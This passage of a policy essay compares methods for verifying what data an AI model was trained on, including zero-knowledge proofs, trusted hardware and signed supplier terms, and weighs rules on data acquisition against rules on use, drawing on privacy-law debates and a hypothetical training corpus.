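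Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model with current techniques, so they prove a property of the finished model instead. The developer commits to the model's weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for 512 tokens and a model with 13 billion weights. The hospital could use such a proof to run a membership test on a closed model and trust the scores, but the test's error rates would stay the same.

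### Signed records from secure hardware

An approach that takes less computation relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of some processors designed to stop even the machine's operator from reading or altering the work inside. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) runs training in such an area. Its software hashes every dataset and model that enters or leaves, and signs the record with a key that the secure hardware generates. Each record includes the hashes of earlier ones, so a verifier can follow the chain from the finished model back to its data. A public log stores the records in a form that exposes later changes.

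In preliminary tests on two small fine-tuning jobs, the method added less than 8 per cent to training time. It requires trust in the chip maker. The three researchers work for Intel, and their prototype uses Intel's secure hardware. They also exclude physical attacks on the machines from their analysis, although a dishonest developer may own the building that houses them. In 2025, support for signed records from graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training, was still a problem.

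### Which method supports which claim

| Method | This data was used | No other data was used | The data was lawfully obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle root alone | No | No | No |
| Proof of learning | Yes, if the record is genuine | Only in segments the verifier retrains | No |
| Protocol of Choi and colleagues | Yes, statistically | Large additions only | No |
| *Training Witnesses* | Yes | Yes, more reliably the more data is hidden | No |
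| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | Yes | Yes, from the starting weights onwards | No |
| *Atlas* | Yes, if the hardware is secure | Yes, if the software admits only recorded inputs | No |
| Supplier's signed terms | No | No | Partly |

A proof that a developer trained on "no other data" rules out only the use of other files. A developer could truthfully provide one after training only on the output of another model that had been trained on a shadow library.

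Methods that examine training cannot show that the data was lawfully obtained, because a computer does the same arithmetic on a purchased novel and a pirated one. That evidence has to come from someone who took part in the acquisition. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) establishes a more general version of this point for computations that depend on outside answers, such as a human judgement, a laboratory result or a web page. In a standard theoretical model, no zero-knowledge method works for all such computations, but one does if the outside source signs each answer.

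For training data, the outside source is the supplier. The hospital could sign a statement containing the hash of its notes, the recipient, the date and the words "research only". The developer would store the statement with the notes and prove that every document in a commercial training run came with a signature and terms that allowed commercial use. If the run included the hospital's notes, the developer could not produce the proof. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes such a proof, which fails if the developer swaps in a document that the data policy does not allow.

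A dishonest vendor can sign a false statement. Most websites do not sign their pages, so another party, perhaps a web archive, would have to attest to the 600,000 pages in the invented corpus by signing each page together with its robots.txt file and the date.

A published root proves that the developer held certain files by the publication date, but not that it had no earlier copy. Anthropic, for example, bought books it had already pirated. A bookseller's signature would have confirmed the purchase without revealing the earlier download. A proof of training would also not include pirated books that a company stores but never trains on.

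### What to install before training

A developer that kept no such records can commit to its files today, but it can rarely prove that these were the files it used last year. Before training starts, it needs:

- signed terms from suppliers, collected when the data arrives
- a dataset root and a fingerprint of the starting weights, both deposited with an outsider
- software that repeats a calculation closely enough for the chosen check
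- storage for checkpoints, random seeds and the other settings needed to restart
- a recorder for each step, whether in software, in secure hardware or on the network

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate the cost of verifying training for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. Their design proves only sampled parts of the run in zero knowledge. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would add 1.6 to 8.2 per cent to the cost of training, and hashing intermediate results another 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. Together these would add roughly $2 million to $10 million to a $100 million run. One copy of the weights takes up 810 gigabytes, so keeping copies from the last 100 steps would need 81 terabytes.

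The auditor would also attach its own recording devices to the network cables between machines. Without them, the developer could invent a consistent set of records for a run that never took place. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also uses such devices. It would recompute random samples in a sealed facility and use zero-knowledge proofs only if they mature.

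Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that their design could help with hazardous data. A developer could promise at the outset that a public classifier would flag less than a stated share of its corpus, then prove this from random samples without showing anyone the text. Nobody has built the system yet. The researchers think a working demonstration would take about three years, and they list thirteen unsolved problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that activate only some of their weights for each token, all of which matter for leading models.

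A proof of training applies to one set of weights, but a chatbot's users cannot see which weights produce its answers. Proofs for individual answers can show which weights were used, and they are advancing faster than proofs of training. Xia and colleagues list one company's figure of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights on a single processor.

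## Comparing rules on acquisition with rules on use

An overseer with few staff has to decide whether to look mainly at how developers obtain data or at what they do with it. In 2014, privacy specialists argued over a similar choice about "big data", the mass collection and analysis of information about people. Most of their arguments also apply to AI training, although one side gave "use" a narrower meaning.

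### The dispute in privacy policy

*Big Data and Privacy* (2014), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), recommended that policy focus more on how organisations use data and less on how they collect it. The advisers argued that nobody can tell at the time of collection what a dataset will reveal. A record of someone's movements may look harmless until an analyst combines it with other data, perhaps using a method not yet invented. People also click through privacy notices without reading them, so their consent means little. The advisers thought regulators could enforce limits on collection only through severe and economically damaging measures. They made a narrow exception for plainly private settings, such as health measurements, if people could give meaningful consent.

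Craig Mundie, a Microsoft adviser and member of the group that prepared the report, made a similar case in his Foreign Affairs article "Privacy Pragmatism". He wanted to put personal data in a "wrapper" that would state how the data could be used and open only for approved programs. MIT Technology Review's *Microsoft Thinks DRM Can Solve the Privacy Problem* (2013) compared this to the digital locks that many companies had put on music files and then abandoned as ineffective and unpopular. *Data Minding*, a reply in Foreign Affairs, notes that people had proposed such wrappers many times in the previous decade without much success.

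In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) makes a newer argument that partly supports Mundie's side. Many laws give extra protection to listed kinds of sensitive data, such as health data, but companies can infer the same facts from ordinary data. Solove therefore wants protection to depend on harm and risk, though he applies that test to collection and transfer as well as use. In "The Great Scrape", he and Woodrow Hartzog criticise collection directly, arguing that scraping personal data from the web conflicts with nearly all the main principles of privacy law.

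Defenders of collection limits reply that holding data is risky even if the holder never misuses it. Brookman and Hans (2013), in *Why Collection Matters*, list five threats: theft by outsiders, misuse by employees, unwanted new uses by the company, government access, and people speaking less freely because they feel watched. Of these, the company fully controls only its own new uses. If the developer of the invented corpus stored the hospital's clinical notes without training on them, it would comply with a ban on commercial training, but outsiders could still steal the notes.

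A promise about use may also not last. Brookman and Hans point out that a company can change its mind, change owners or go out of business. In 2000, the failed toy retailer Toysmart tried to sell customer data it had promised not to share. Governments can change the rules too. Bedoya and Vladeck (2014) recount that in 1942 Congress repealed the confidentiality protections of the US census, and the Census Bureau gave the War Department block-by-block data on where Japanese Americans lived. The government later interned many of them.

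Schneier, in *The Concerted Effort to Remove Data Collection Restrictions*, guesses that companies prefer rules on use because they can slowly get those rules loosened once they have the data. He is speculating about motives, but the risk exists even if no one plans it.

PCAST concluded that only the use of data can be regulated, because once data exists, nobody can be sure of destroying every copy. Its critics concluded from the same fact that there is more reason to prevent collection, since nobody can reliably undo it.

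### Whether training counts as a use

PCAST defined a use as an event that can harm a person or group, such as an insurer rejecting someone because of a prediction. It did not count analysis as use. Training a model is much closer to analysis, so the hospital's notes would not be "used" until someone did something with the finished model.

The argument for regulating use in PCAST's 2014 report is mostly an argument for regulating deployment. PCAST also doubted that advance limits on how data may be applied would work, and "research only" is such a limit. Citing the report in favour of rules on training therefore takes its argument further than PCAST did.

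Hoofnagle (2014), in *Comments on PCAST Report*, called the exemption for analysis a loophole. His example was Edward Snowden's allegation that National Security Agency employees passed around sexually explicit pictures the agency had intercepted. The employees could call this analysis if nobody made an official decision based on the pictures, but the people in them would hardly feel less violated.

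PCAST's main reasons for exempting analysis were that it does not directly affect anyone and that outsiders may be unable to see it. Outsiders do see little of AI training, but waiting until deployment to apply rules can be too late if the developer publishes the model's weights.

### Use rules in credit reporting

The United States has long experience with use rules in credit reporting. Credit bureaus collect information about people's debts and sell reports to lenders, landlords and employers. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lists the purposes for which a bureau may supply a report and forbids all others. This is stricter than PCAST's approach, which would allow any use except harmful ones.

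Hoofnagle thinks the results should worry anyone who wants to rely on rules on use. The FTC accused the credit bureau Equifax of improperly selling data to a company that resold it to firms marketing to people in financial distress. In a study of 1,000 consumers, 26 per cent had errors in their credit reports serious enough to affect their scores. People also struggled to complain. According to the FTC, more than a million calls to two of the bureaus went unanswered.

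Not all of these failures count against use rules. The errors came largely from matching records to the wrong people, which could also happen under a strict collection rule. Hoofnagle also describes a success, in which a condition on what bureaus could report changed what they acquired. Before the Act, bureaus gathered gossip about people's drinking and sex lives. Because the Act requires bureaus to delete disputed information they cannot verify, they had less reason to collect gossip.

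Companies have also challenged use rules as restrictions on free speech. The credit bureau Trans Union argued that the First Amendment protected its sales of marketing lists. It lost, but in Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011) the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale and use of prescription records for marketing. Hoofnagle expected collection limits to escape such challenges. That expectation now seems too confident, since in 2018 a federal appeals court struck down Idaho's ban on secretly recording farm operations.

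### Whether a flow fits its context

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, proposes a test that covers both acquisition and use. Under her theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting it came from. Those norms depend on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's illness but may not tell the patient's employer.

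The theory explains why people object to some scraping of pages that anyone may read. Members of a support forum for a rare disease write for one another, so a company that collects their posts to train a chatbot changes both the recipient and the terms. The theory also identifies the violation in the hospital case, where the hospital sent its notes to a permitted recipient on clear terms that the developer later broke. To apply the test, an overseer therefore needs to know both how the developer acquired the data and what it did with the data afterward.

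Contextual integrity is harder to apply where norms are unsettled. People disagree about whether a published novel is appropriate training material, and the theory does not cover what a developer should pay for it. A regulator would have to turn such norms into specific rules before it could fine anyone.

Nissenbaum also opposes regulating use alone. *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use* (Schneier, 2016) describes a lecture in which she argued that holding people's data gives the collector power to interfere in their lives. On this view, that power is a harm even if the collector never exercises it. The argument is persuasive for a company that stores millions of private messages but hardly applies to one that stores old novels.

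### Comparing the rules

The table compares the two kinds of rule as they apply to training data.

| | Acquisition rule | Use rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who has evidence of a breach | Often the supplier or website as well as the developer | Mainly the developer |
| Whether it prevents harm | Yes, if someone notices the acquisition in time | Yes, if someone checks before training |
| How well it fits the harm | Poorly, if a lawfully obtained copy does the same damage | Well, if legislators foresaw the harmful use |
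| Whether it covers later recipients | Usually only if they must check the source | Often, but the terms may not reach them |
| How an intermediary can defeat it | By acquiring the data first and passing it on | By removing the terms or generating new data |
| What it costs small developers | Purchases and licences | Logs, reviews and audits |

The best argument for acquisition rules is that suppliers and websites often have their own records, which can serve as evidence. Shen and colleagues add that vendors and the workers who collect or label data may know that a developer's account is false. Training rarely has such witnesses, and even the company may be unsure what happened. Drawing on experience with privacy lawsuits, Hoofnagle says companies often cannot identify which employees had access to customer data, and so cannot tell how anyone used it.

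This advantage is smaller for pirated data, which is why the authors relied on Meta's own command histories. An outsider that has enough documents, as the hospital does, can also sometimes get evidence of training by testing the model.

Acquisition rules apply earlier than rules on use, so they can prevent harm. Edith Ramirez, then head of the FTC, said that "information that is not collected in the first place can't be misused" (quoted by Bedoya and Vladeck). But acquisition rules can do this only if someone notices the collection in time. Anthropic, for example, had already trained on pirated books by the time authors sued.

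Regulators can also apply a use rule before any harm occurs. A data access committee, for example, reviews a project before releasing genomic data. O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous text before training, which kept their models from learning much of it. Applying a rule this early requires someone to know in advance which uses are harmful, but Bedoya and Vladeck note that society often recognises a harmful use only afterwards, especially when it hurts an unpopular group.

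Consent at the point of acquisition has the same weakness. *Autonomy v Autonomy in Information* (2024), a review of a book by the privacy scholar Ignacio Cofone, agrees with him that consent agreements are always incomplete, because people cannot foresee what a company will later infer from their data. Cofone proposes making companies liable for the harm they cause. Liability would cover unforeseen uses, but victims would have to connect the harm to the data, and some harm cannot be repaired.

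### When buying the data changes little

Rules on use are most clearly needed where a developer can obtain data lawfully and still cause the harm. Suppose the developer of the invented corpus could buy and scan a second-hand copy of each of its 150,000 pirated books for $15, or $2.25 million in total. The pirated copies would cost $465 million at the Anthropic settlement's rate of roughly $3,100 per work, if all of them qualified.

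Such a large penalty gives the developer a strong reason to buy the books, but their authors would receive nothing from second-hand sales. The model would learn from the same text and could still produce the flood of competing novels that Judge Chhabria worried about in his ruling on Meta. The rule would therefore benefit authors who object to piracy but not those who object to the model.

A model can learn dangerous knowledge from lawfully acquired data. For example, a developer with a journal subscription can obtain a paper about making a virus more transmissible, and a model trained on that copy learns as much as one trained on a stolen copy.

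Use rules can also prevent harm from data that a company has to collect for ordinary reasons. The retailer Target used customers' purchases to work out which of them were pregnant. Bedoya and Vladeck, who generally defend collection limits, accept that one would not have helped here, since a shop has to record its sales. A ban on medical profiling could have helped.

Some harms happen at acquisition. When Meta's computers uploaded pieces of pirated books to strangers, any damage was done whether or not Meta later trained on the books. A scraper can overload a small website even if the scraper's operator then deletes the pages. A rule that applied only to training would leave these victims without a remedy.

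### Later recipients and intermediaries

A simple ban on breaking into databases does not cover an honest buyer who purchases the contents from the company that broke in. Legislators can add a duty to check where data came from, as European data protection authorities expect of companies that deploy someone else's model.

A statutory ban on a use can apply to everyone who holds the data, however many times it has changed hands. Terms set by a supplier are weaker, because a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. PCAST wanted such terms to stay attached to data when someone copied it. It said that US intelligence agencies and some large companies already had systems that did this, and that such systems could spread more widely within five years with enough demand. Jewitt and colleagues' audit of licences showed that this has not happened on the open web.

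An intermediary can get around either kind of rule. It can collect data under a research exception and publish a list that companies use, as LAION did, or it can train a model on restricted text and sell the model's output. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that developers usually add safeguards after the main training, so an earlier internal version of a model could still generate dangerous material. A ban on training on stolen documents might not cover this generated text.

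A rule about content is harder to avoid in this way. If the law forbids training on instructions for making a nerve agent, a filter can look for them in any text, and the inspector does not need to know the source or whether a person or a model wrote it. This works for hazardous knowledge and illegal images, but not for copyright or consent, because a developer may be allowed to use the same words from one supplier but not from another.

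### Costs for small developers and researchers

Acquisition rules favour developers with money. Anthropic bought millions of books, which a university laboratory could not afford to do. Licences can also be exclusive, which may leave rivals unable to get the data at any price. Small developers therefore depend heavily on free collections such as Common Crawl, which many news sites now block.

Rules on use let a small developer work with free data but require it to keep records. *Data Minding* describes Mundie's plan as draconian because regulators would require every organisation that wanted to use personal data to register and submit to audits. This would add work for a large company's existing compliance department, while a three-person team might have to hire someone to do it.

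Keeping records need not be burdensome, since software can log which files a training run reads. Reviews are more burdensome, as the delays in releasing genomic data show. Exemptions for researchers can help, although intermediaries may exploit them.

### What each check finds in the invented corpus

The table shows how many of the breaching documents in the invented corpus a perfect check of each kind would find, and how the figures change if the developer buys the pirated books or if the law does not make no-training signals binding. The acquisition check finds more in the original corpus only because of how that corpus was constructed. The figures show what each check misses and are not estimates of how often real developers break the rules.

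| | Documents in breach | Found by acquisition check | Found by use check | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 260,000 | 170,000 (65%) | 110,000 (42%) | 20,000 |
| Developer buys the 150,000 books | 110,000 | 20,000 (18%) | 110,000 (100%) | 20,000 |
| No-training signals are not binding | 220,000 | 170,000 (77%) | 50,000 (23%) | 0 |

After the developer buys the books, the acquisition check finds only the pages taken from behind a paywall. When an acquisition rule works well, therefore, the use check has to catch a larger share of the remaining breaches.

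Real checks miss some breaches. If the acquisition check caught half the breaches it looked for in the original corpus, it would find 85,000 documents. The use check would have to catch 77 per cent of the breaches it looked for to find as many. That is hard when the developer holds the evidence and membership tests miss most documents that appear only once in training.

Counting documents also gives a clinical note and a web page equal weight. Only the use check finds the 50,000 notes. If each misused note does more than 2.2 times as much harm as any other document in breach, the use check finds more harm overall, despite finding fewer documents. An overseer therefore has to decide which breaches matter most before choosing a check.

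### Rules that combine the two

Bedoya and Vladeck consider it "perfectly possible" to limit both collection and use. The simplest combination makes lawful acquisition a condition of lawful training, as the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining does.

If such a condition applied to the whole hypothetical corpus, training on the pirated books would breach a use rule too. A perfect use check would then find all 260,000 documents, but only if the overseer could see how the developer got them. It would still miss any pirated books that a developer stored but never trained on.

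A second design applies the data's terms to the model trained on it. PCAST suggested that software could work out the conditions on an output from the conditions on its inputs. If a model took on the strictest terms in its training data, the hospital's notes would make the developer's whole model research-only. The NIH already applies a similar principle to models trained on its genomic data.

A rule that a model inherits the restrictions on its training data gives a developer a strong reason to sort that data before training. The rule can also be disproportionate, since one mislabelled document could restrict a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Two datasets might have incompatible terms that leave the model with no permitted use. The rule seems better suited to specialised models trained on a few known datasets than to a general chatbot.

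A third design combines permission at acquisition with logged use:

1. The supplier gives the developer a signed permission for the files.
2. Before a training run, software compares each permission with the run's stated purpose and rejects files that do not match.
3. The software logs the files it accepts, and the developer deposits a fingerprint of the log with an outsider.
4. The supplier receives a notice whenever a run uses its files, so it can object if the purpose is wrong.

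In the invented corpus, this software would reject the clinical notes because their permission covers only research, and the shadow-library books and paywalled pages because they have no valid permission. For ordinary web pages, the software would have to rely on a saved copy of the site's signals instead of a signed permission. It would reject the other 40,000 pages with a no-training signal and accept the remaining 740,000 documents.

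A dishonest developer could get around this by running a second training program without the software, or by describing a commercial run as research. The notices help with false descriptions, since a hospital that supplied data for a cancer study would see if the developer then launched a medical chatbot. To find an unlogged run, however, the notices do not help, and the overseer would need technical checks that do not yet work for the largest models.

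The reporting duties that Hausenloy and colleagues propose for vendors and large developers could expose some omissions with less effort. If officials could compare the two sets of reports, they could spot a dataset that a vendor reported supplying but the developer did not report. The developer might have a good explanation, such as having bought the data without ever training on it, but officials would know what to ask. The comparison would not reveal data passed on secretly.

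These designs work best for data that someone deliberately supplies, and least well for the old copies of the web that developers already hold, because nobody gave permission when those were made. Hausenloy and colleagues cite estimates that developers could use up the suitable public text between 2026 and 2032. If developers then depend more on data they have to buy or request, suppliers will be able to attach terms to a larger share of training data.

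The reporting duty would apply only to developers above a certain size, which would exempt most researchers. But a small intermediary could then assemble a large unlicensed corpus without reporting it and sell it to a developer that would have had to report collecting it. To prevent this, the rule would also have to require the buyer to report the original sources of the data.
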